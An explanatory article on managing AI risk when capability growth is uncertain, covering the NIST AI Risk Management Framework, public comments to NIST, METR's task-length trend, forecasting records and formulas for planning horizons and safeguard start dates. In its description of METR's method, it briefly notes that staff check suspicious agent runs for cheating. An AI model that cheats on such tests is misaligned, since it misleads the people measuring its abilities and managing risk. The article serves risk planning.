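# Managing AI risk when the speed of progress is uncertain: planning horizons, early triggers and updating the rules

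## What risk frameworks do, and why fast change is a problem for them

A risk management framework is a documented procedure for finding, assessing, treating and monitoring risks, and for assigning responsibility for them. Banks and insurers have worked under such procedures for decades. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies now have their own versions for AI, which cover harms ranging from a chatbot giving bad medical advice to someone using a powerful model to attack a power grid.

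Organisations apply risk frameworks to AI systems that appear after the frameworks are written. Nobody knows in advance how much more those systems will be able to do, or when. A framework written for slow progress can leave an organisation without safeguards when a new ability arrives early, while one written for very fast progress can burden it with precautions against dangers that stay hypothetical for years.

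The uncertainty matters most for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) cites systems such as GPT-3, DALL-E 2 and PaLM as examples of recent advances, but newer models have long since overtaken them. Many products can also be built on one frontier model, so a single fault may show up in several industries at once.

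### The four functions of the NIST framework

The main general framework in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards and guidance, released it in January 2023 after Congress called for it in a 2020 law. The framework is voluntary and applies to any industry and any use of AI. Barrett and colleagues point out that insurers and courts may still expect a developer to have followed it as part of taking due care, and that regulators sometimes turn such guidance into binding rules.

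NIST defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. In the simplest version an assessor multiplies the two. The work of managing risk then falls under four functions:

- Govern is the standing organisation: policies, named roles, a stated tolerance for risk and a timetable for reviews.
- Map is the description of a system in its setting, with its purposes, its users and the ways it could do harm.
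- Measure is testing and tracking.
- Manage is the decision about what to do, followed by monitoring and the response to incidents.

Govern applies across the other three functions, and NIST expects most organisations to move to Map once Govern is in place. The four functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories of desired outcomes. NIST says these are not a checklist, and organisations may choose among them.

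Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about medicines. One risk is that the chatbot gives a wrong dose and a patient follows it. The framework might be applied to that risk as follows, using invented figures. Under Govern, the hospital's managers make the chief pharmacist responsible, schedule a yearly review, and decide to tolerate at most one dangerous answer per thousand questions about doses. They have to choose this limit themselves because NIST deliberately doesn't set one. Under Map, staff write down what the chatbot is for and who will use it, including unexpected users such as a parent asking about a small child. Under Measure, pharmacists ask the chatbot a thousand test questions and find four dangerous answers, four times the managers' limit. At that rate, if patients ask 500 such questions a week, they will get about two dangerous answers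 a week.

The next step is Manage, for which NIST names four possible responses to a risk: mitigating it, transferring it to someone else, avoiding it or accepting it. The hospital mitigates the risk by sending every question about doses to a human pharmacist. It then repeats the test, records the remaining risk, and keeps a way to switch the chatbot off. It uses patients' complaints in the next round of mapping.

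### How time defeats the procedure

Every step in that example concerns the chatbot the hospital has today. The managers' planning horizon, which is how far into the future their risk assessment looks, is one year because that is when the next review falls. They leave anything they do not expect within that year off the list of risks.

Now suppose the supplier may one day offer a version that can write prescriptions into patients' records without help. For the hospital, this would be a capability milestone: a specified thing that no AI system can yet do and that would change the risks if one could. Staff believe it is five years away, so they leave it out of their assessment, but it arrives after eighteen months. The hospital needs new access controls, and these have a lead time, the time from deciding to build a safeguard until it works. If the lead time is two years, the hospital would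 have had to start work six months before its first assessment to have the controls ready in time, however carefully it tested the original chatbot.

A short horizon also hides dangers that are small in any one year. An event with a 2% chance each year has about an 18% chance of happening within ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰), if the years are independent. An assessor who looks only one year ahead records 2% every time and may never see a reason to act. Barrett and colleagues call this accrued risk and include it among the systemic risks they want organisations to look for.

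The text of a framework also goes out of date. This is a familiar problem for single assessments. Barrett and colleagues collected what earlier risk guidance said about time, and found that NIST had advised organisations in its 2012 guide to information security to decide how long an assessment's results stay usable. In later guidance on bias in AI, NIST warned against assessing impacts only once, at the start of a long project. This advice helps an organisation repeat its assessment, but it doesn't help much when the framework that sets out what to assess is out of date.

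Version 1.0 is a mild example. One of its appendices lists the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, among the things earlier guidance could not address. NIST covered those risks more fully in a separate profile, a supplement that adapts the general framework to one kind of technology or use. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency released that profile on 26 July 2024, eighteen months after version 1.0. Until then, organisations using generative AI had the framework's four functions but no NIST profile for applying them. A concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, followed in April 2026.

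General wording goes out of date more slowly. An instruction to track emerging risks is as sound in 2026 as it was in 2023, but it gives the hospital very little guidance on what to look for. A framework that names particular abilities and tests will be more useful for a while and then go out of date.

### What people told NIST in 2021

NIST heard about these problems before it drafted its risk framework. In July 2021 it published a request for information, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), in the government's official journal. NIST asked for comments on twelve topics, beginning with the greatest challenges in managing AI risks.

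Researchers at UC Berkeley replied in September 2021 and also commented on the later drafts. They treated uncertainty about how fast and how much AI capabilities would change as a distinct challenge, because AI had sometimes advanced much sooner than most researchers expected. They asked for guidance on future-proofing that would tell organisations to look further ahead than they usually do and to consider what would happen if milestones they expected much later came early. They thought the first version should cover long-term risks, because near-term decisions affect what those risks will be.

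The Berkeley researchers also wanted the length of the horizon to depend on an AI system's generality, meaning the range of tasks it can adapt to. The owner of a program that only reads X-rays can list most of its uses, but people find uses for a general model after release that its developer never planned. Barrett and colleagues later described a similar process, in which an organisation would first assess how general a system is and, if the result was high, assess it in more depth, more often and looking further ahead. They hoped the first step could be quick and cheap for narrow systems, which are the majority, so that only a few systems would need the extra work.

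In *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Englander and Wang (2021) argued more bluntly for considering long-term risks. They wrote that many experts expected very advanced AI to pose catastrophic risks within the next few decades, but that decision makers often dismissed this as science fiction without examining the arguments. They added that research that could reduce those risks was already possible, yet very few organisations were thinking about it.

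The same submission raised the problem that some risks have no usable number attached, because the event is rare, data are missing, or nobody knows the risk exists. A procedure that multiplies likelihood by harm cannot assess these risks. James P. Howard, one of the contributors, referred NIST to economic research on decisions under uncertainty, which deals with how to act on incomplete information. Englander and Wang's group also recommended the rules for bank and insurance risk as models for structuring the response.

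The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on reducing the risks of powerful technologies, asked NIST in its *Response to the request for Information* to deal with effects that are long-term, improbable, systemic and severe. It was concerned partly about scale. A recommendation algorithm that radicalises one user in a thousand may look safe to its developer, but across 100 million users it would radicalise 100,000 people. Like the Berkeley researchers, the institute wanted NIST to include generality in its list of characteristics that bear on whether an AI system deserves trust. It also asked that the framework avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what future AI could do.

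The institute's sharpest comment was about NIST's plan to make the framework a "living document" that it would update as knowledge grew. NIST had also written that some aspects of trustworthy AI might not be "sufficiently developed" for the first version, and the institute worried that the promise of later updates could become a reason to leave out uncertain risks, including irreversible ones. It proposed that NIST at least tell users about such risks as they came to light, even if only to say that they needed more research, much as the US Food and Drug Administration issues safety alerts about medicines and devices.

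### What became of the requests

For a while, NIST seemed to be taking a long-term view. In its concept paper of December 2021, it gave the evaluation of effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as an example of AI's special challenges. It also wrote of the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", where alignment means that a system pursues what people intend. Both phrases follow the Future of Life Institute's earlier submission almost word for word. In *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022), the institute thanked NIST for including them and added that a tool without these ideas would do its users a disservice.

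The passage was gone by January 2023. The closest remark in version 1.0 is in the executive summary, which says that AI risks can be long- or short-term and high- or low-probability. The final text partly reflects the 2021 requests.

| Request | Result in AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Look further ahead than usual | Left out. NIST sets no planning horizon, and organisations choose how often to review |
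| Consider milestones that may arrive early | Left out |
| Treat generality as a characteristic that bears on trust | Left out of the seven characteristics NIST lists |
| Avoid assuming an upper limit on capability | Left out |
| Address the alignment of more powerful systems | In the concept paper, then dropped |
| Cover risks that nobody can yet measure | Taken up. Organisations should consider ways to track them |
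| Cover uses beyond the intended one | Taken up under Map |
| Cover catastrophic risk | Taken up briefly, with advice to stop |
| Explain how updates will work | Partly taken up, with version numbers and a formal review by 2028 |

NIST mostly accepted the requests about reacting to surprises. It says organisations should regularly identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks, and have procedures for responding to previously unknown risks. It also warns that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low, which partly addresses the point about missing numbers. NIST was much less receptive to the requests about looking for surprises beforehand.

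In version 1.0 of its voluntary framework, NIST advises that where catastrophic risks "are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. But it does not specify which abilities in a model would show that such a risk is present, or which safeguards should exist by then. A framework can specify this with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A company can go further and make an if-then commitment, a promise made in advance to take a named measure if a named capability appears. For instance, it might promise to withhold a model from the public if tests find that the model gives real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Neither approach requires anyone to know when the capability will appear, though someone still has to build the safeguards in time.

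NIST held back partly because it wanted guidance that a very broad range of organisations could adopt, and most of them are more like the hospital than a frontier model developer. A duty to study distant milestones would cost them money and might produce little beyond speculation. Barrett and colleagues also report that NIST saw a need to turn high-level principles on catastrophic risk into steps people could follow, but assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write those steps in depth for version 1.0.

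These reasons justify keeping the general text short better than they justify leaving out planning horizons. The assessment of generality was proposed to spare ordinary users the expense. The hospital builds no models, but milestones that arrive early can still put it at risk because its supplier can change the product it uses.

Barrett and colleagues, all at UC Berkeley, wrote some of the missing steps as a supplement that NIST or anyone else could use. Under the supplement, an organisation reassesses risks at least at planned milestones in a system's life or at regular intervals, such as yearly, whichever comes first. For high-stakes uses and for very powerful or general systems, it also considers whether any of its answers would change if it looked beyond the next year. It then adds trigger events to its list of risks. These are unplanned events that should prompt a new assessment or some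 other response. Suggested triggers include the failure of a safeguard and the arrival of a capability earlier than anyone expected. The second puts the 2021 request into practice, and the hospital could adopt it as a rule to reassess before switching to any version that can act on patients' records.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest that developers of the most advanced general models limit how quickly they increase training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each model would use no more than about three times the compute of the previous one, with testing after each increase, so that testers have a chance of catching a new ability while it is still only partly formed. The group offers this for consideration, as an example of what a later profile might contain, and does not claim that three is the exact safe figure.

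NIST is now revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. A notice above the *Executive Summary* (2023) on NIST's website cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The notice does not mention adding a planning horizon or capability milestones.

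## How fast capabilities grow, and how well the speed can be predicted

To prepare for a capability milestone, an organisation needs some idea of when AI will reach it. Forecasters extend past trends, predict test scores from the computing power that goes into a model, survey experts, or combine the estimates of many people. All four methods have produced badly wrong dates. Most of the errors over the past two years put milestones too late, though some famous predictions put them too early.

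### Extending a trend: METR's measure of task length

To extend a trend, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and reads off the date when it reaches a milestone. The date will be wrong if growth changes pace. The method also needs a quantity that people can measure in the same way for years, and most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, don't last that long. Models soon score close to 100%, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

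METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a quantity with no fixed top. It measures the length of task an AI agent can finish, counted in the time a human expert would need. (An agent is a model that has tools, such as a command line, and works through many steps by itself.) Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The procedure, which METR sets out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

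1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.
3. The agent tries each task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores.
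4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve is a logistic one. If h is the length of a task and H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With H at two hours and b at 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. METR calls H the 50% time horizon, and publishes an 80% version too. Neither has anything to do with a planning horizon, so "task length" is the safer name here.

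People often misread task length. A task length of two hours refers to the time a person would need, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, with a task length of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knew the code would be faster.

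Kwa and colleagues put the task length of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading Anthropic model of early 2025, at about 50 minutes. They found that the task length of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the accompanying post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR was fairly confident of a rate between one and four doublings a year, and expected agents to handle many week-long tasks if the trend lasted another two to four years.

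Later estimates showed faster growth. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with 228 tasks, the doubling time depended heavily on the starting year. The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated the measure with much longer tasks in November 2026. By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That was twenty months after METR's original forecast and slightly earlier than its predicted range.

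| Estimate published | Period it covers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days (about 6.5 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (about 4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (about 2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The January revision raised GPT-5's task length by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. Measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and by May 2026 it was warning that any result above 16 hours was unreliable.

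### From a doubling time to a date

If task length is H0 today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is H0 × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to a milestone H* and solving for t gives

t = d × log2(H*/H0)

An agent that can finish eight-hour tasks needs 4.4 doublings to reach tasks of 167 hours, about a working month, because they are 20.9 times as long. That takes about 17.5 months if the doubling time is 4 months, and about 31 if it is 7. An agent starting from a 40-hour week, the figure for November 2026, needs only 2.1 doublings, which take between seven and eight months at the latest rate and a little over fourteen at the original one.

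An error in the doubling time changes the forecast wait proportionally, while an error in today's task length shifts the date by a fixed amount. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the doubling time is four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested.

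The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the task lengths of 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, but rose steadily at other lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A past period of fast growth may be partly due to AI systems passing through this easier range.

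Choosing H* is harder still. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write that nobody knows which task length corresponds to that point, or whether any finite length does, and that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings themselves will speed up. The forecast depends heavily on these choices. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required task length from three years of work to one. These changes, along with results from new models, moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

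### Predicting scores from training compute

A developer can also forecast a model's test score from the amount of compute used to train it. The developer trains several small models with different amounts of compute, fits a curve to their scores, and uses the curve to estimate the score of a model it has not yet built.

In a hypothetical example, a model trained with 10^24 operations answers 10% of the questions on a test correctly, and one trained with ten times as many operations answers 25%. The odds of a correct answer have tripled, from 1:9 to 1:3. If each further tenfold increase also triples the odds, the next two models will score 50% and 75%. A forecaster who added 15 points each time would predict 40% and 55%, which is too low because test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, with small gains at the bottom, large gains in the middle and small gains again near the top.

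This method gives a score for a given amount of compute, so anyone who wants a date also has to forecast how quickly companies will buy chips and how quickly algorithms will improve. Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same chips. Forecasters combine the two in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company uses four times the training compute and its algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. The AI Futures Project's model uses effective compute, but it still needs METR's task lengths or some other measure to estimate how much a milestone requires. The curve can also fail to predict an ability that appears suddenly between two sizes of model.

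### Surveys and panels

Experts can consider evidence that trend curves leave out, such as a promising idea that hasn't yet improved benchmark scores. Researchers survey many experts for a date or a probability and usually report the median. But knowing how to build AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting its progress, and the answers can be out of date by the time they are published.

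Mathematics is the most extreme example. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers from leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate, although formal validation could take several years. Todd (2026), who compares the two dates in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports having given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

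The organisers of a forecasting panel ask precise questions with deadlines, collect a numerical estimate from each member and combine the estimates, often by taking the median. Once the answers are known, the organisers can score the members and learn whose forecasts to trust. Combining estimates cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If the whole panel wrongly expects a recent burst of progress to fade, the median forecast will contain the same error.

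### The record

In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI who had joined such a panel in August 2025, reviewed 18 months of predictions. He found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and he estimated that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

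| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: METR's 80% task length | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
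| Superforecasters: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most on both tests. The forecasts missed mainly because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step when it is about as big as one from 10% to 20%.

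Giving a range did not help forecasters much either. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast that the 50% task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) already thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November the best models had reached about 40 hours, the top of her forecast range.

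AI performance has also improved quickly outside the usual tests. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next models in its comparison. The best score thus doubled four times in thirteen months. It can't keep doubling at that rate, because little more than one further doubling would take it past 100%.

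Some forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described a very rapid rise to superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably good arguments that the length of tasks AI could complete might reach eight hours by that August. It fell far short, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but without any very large jumps. Prominent public claims did worse, with four of the five predictions that had come due on AI Forecast Ledger's grading site, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), having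 failed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The site selects the most prominent predictions, which are usually the boldest, so its tally reveals little about careful forecasters. Todd's list is skewed the other way because it favours tests that a computer can mark, where AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Many of the misses in the table also share a cause, the faster trend after 2024, so they are closer to one large error than to five independent ones. That makes them weaker evidence of a lasting bias.

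### Why progress could slow

Larger models need more chips and electricity, and chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build. They also need funding, and Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warned that investors might pull back if AI didn't become profitable. Revenue has since grown faster than almost anyone forecast, which weakens that argument but doesn't refute it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. If the next gain in ability costs more than most customers will pay, AI companies have less reason to invest in it.

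The supply of good training data is another limit. Developers have used much of the text that people have written, and have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. This works well for code and mathematics because a program can check the answer, but less well for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations for AI in METR's November tests, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

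Scaling up reinforcement learning may also have given capabilities a one-time boost. A company that uses 1% of its computing budget for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on its other work, but once the share reaches half, the amount can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

Leicht also mentions that some researchers believe language models are the wrong design for tasks that need more independent action. Agents that finish a week's worth of programming have made this belief harder to hold, at least for software. But Leicht's main point was that progress could resume very quickly after a plateau, at a time when politicians had lost interest and come to distrust earlier warnings. This could happen because chips would keep getting cheaper and businesses would keep connecting AI to their systems.

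### Why it could speed up

AI companies now use AI to do AI research. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It also warned that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of how much agents are doing.

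Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still considers people central to the work.

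Evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists this among the main conclusions, and also that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

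Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Effective compute grows through more chips and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the growth and chips keep growing at their old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of each, so a threefold gain with the same computing power needs nine times the labour. Cotra's range for the increase in labour is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

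If better AI keeps adding to research labour, the speed-up could reinforce itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, the group's most bullish member gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of research now looks closer, but thinks a runaway process is far from inevitable. A twofold speed-up without more computing power rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later.

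Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that the trend in task length describes real work at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared a task length projected from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The projection for the best models of September 2026 was 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

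OpenAI's published success rates fit both sides of this dispute. A METR-style curve through the rates for the two bands of task length suggests that agents succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time barely rose, from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough because the 80% lengths fall well outside the bands OpenAI reported, and because researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved. Still, an agent can get much better at finishing long tasks some of the time without becoming reliable on short ones.

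### Why a score is not a measure of risk

Test scores can make AI look more capable than it is in practice. METR (2025) had an agent work on real software projects, where it passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time. Reviewers read a sample of its submissions and found none they could merge without further work. More recent models have the same problem in milder form. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for employees. Harm may also depend on things that no model supplies, such as the ingredients for a poison whose recipe the model gave correctly.

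A modest score can also hide a serious risk, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If an agent breaks into a given kind of system on 5% of independent attempts, fifty tries give it a 92% chance of getting in at least once. The true figure may be much lower, because attempts often aren't independent, as suggested by the third of tasks that GPT-5 never solved. Even so, a manager would be wrong to treat a 5% success rate as mostly harmless. Poor testing can also hide ability, if the testers give a model the wrong tools or too little time, or if the test is too easy to tell strong models apart.

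A ten-point rise on a benchmark doesn't correspond to a fixed change in risk. It might not change what an attacker can do, or it might make a previously impossible attack cheap. For each milestone, a risk manager has to work out how reliable an AI would need to be, how many attempts it would get and what else would stand in the way.

### What a risk manager can take from this

A range of dates is a better forecast than a single date. A manager can produce a range by putting several doubling times through the formula and giving each a probability. The example below uses invented probabilities to estimate when agents will reach a working month, starting from 40 hours on 20 November 2026.

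| Pace from here | Doubling time | Probability | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up further | 2 months | 20% | Late March 2027 |
| Latest rate continues | 3.6 months | 45% | Early July 2027 |
| Growth returns to its 2019–2025 rate | 7 months | 25% | Early February 2028 |
| Growth slows well below that | 12 months | 10% | December 2028 |

On these numbers, the milestone has a 65% chance of arriving by early July 2027. A safeguard that takes a year to build would probably be late even if work began at once. An error in today's task length could shift the second row by about four months either way. If the manager's experts can't agree on the probabilities at all, the organisation needs a way to plan without using probabilities.

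The record justifies putting substantial weight on the early rows, since careful forecasters have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. But forecasters have been correcting themselves, so the record doesn't justify making every date earlier by the size of the last error. Todd had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates earlier several times this year. A manager who moves these forecasters' latest estimates another year earlier may be correcting the same error twice.

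## How far ahead a risk assessment should look

The hospital's managers looked one year ahead because their next review was a year away. They would have done better to base their planning horizon on how long their safeguards take to build. An organisation that needs three years to build a safeguard has to know about the danger at least three years before it arrives. How much further it should look depends on how often it reviews its risks.

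### Lead time plus the gap between reviews

Suppose an organisation reviews its risks every R years, looks H years ahead each time, and needs L years to build a certain safeguard. A milestone that will arrive just after the end of the horizon does not make today's list. Staff first see it at the next review, when only H − R years remain. They finish in time only if

H − R ≥ L, so H ≥ L + R

If a safeguard takes three years to put in place and reviews happen every second January, starting in 2027, the horizon must be at least five years to cover the work and the two years between reviews. With a five-year horizon, a milestone expected in February 2032 is one month too far ahead to be included in the first review. Staff list it in January 2029, start work at once and have the safeguard running in January 2032, a month before they need it.

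With a two-year horizon, the first review also misses a milestone due in February 2029. In January 2029 staff learn that it is a month away, and their safeguard, which takes three years to prepare, is ready almost three years late. Better timing helps only a little, because staff can never see a milestone more than two years ahead and the safeguard is therefore always at least a year late.

| Horizon | Warning staff get | Milestones that arrive before the safeguard | Delay |
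|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 to 2 years | All | 1 to 3 years |
| 3 years | 1 to 3 years | Nearly all | Up to 2 years |
| 4 years | 2 to 4 years | About half | Up to 1 year |
| 5 years | 3 to 5 years | None | None |

More frequent reviews reduce the horizon an organisation needs, but never below L. An organisation that held reviews daily would still have to look three years ahead. The formula assumes that work begins on the day of the review. If managers usually take a year to approve the money, the horizon has to be a year longer.

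Some review cycles are long. Barrett and colleagues wanted their guidance to stay usable for ten years, because they assumed that NIST's AI framework and its users would take about that long to go through an update. They note that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) typically reviews its standards every five years. If a company reconsidered its list of dangers only every five years, and a safeguard took three years to put in place, each review would need to look eight years ahead.

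### When work has to start

Nobody knows the arrival date of a milestone, so an organisation has to decide what chance of being late it will accept. Call that chance e. If work starts at time s, the safeguard is ready at s + L, and it is late if the milestone comes first. Let q(e) be the date by which the milestone has a probability e of having arrived, which statisticians call the e-quantile. The chance of being late stays at or below e as long as s + L is no later than q(e). The latest start date is therefore

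s = q(e) − L

Suppose forecasters' median estimate puts the milestone six years away, and they give a 10% chance that it comes within two years. The safeguard takes three years to put in place. To keep the chance of being late to 10%, work should have begun a year ago (2 − 3 = −1). A manager who plans by the median would see three years of slack (6 − 3 = 3), but using all of it means accepting a 50% chance of being late.

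The chances in between can be estimated by fitting a lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times, through those two points. On that curve, a safeguard started today has about a 21% chance of being late. Waiting one year raises that to 32%, and waiting two years to 42%. If there is a one-in-three chance that the safeguard will take five years instead of the expected three, the chance of being late rises to about 28% even with a start today.

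The early date should also decide which milestones go on the list: a milestone belongs there if q(e) falls within the next L + R years. In this example, reviews every two years would call for a five-year horizon, and the median arrival is six years away. A manager who chose milestones by their median dates would leave this one out and look again in two years, when the latest start date would be three years in the past.

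The hospital had the same problem. With yearly reviews and a two-year lead time for access controls, its horizon should have been three years, but staff left out the prescribing version because they expected it to arrive later than that. If someone had asked them when the chance of its arrival would reach 10%, they might have said two years and started work on the controls at once. The controls would then have come six months after the new version instead of two years after.

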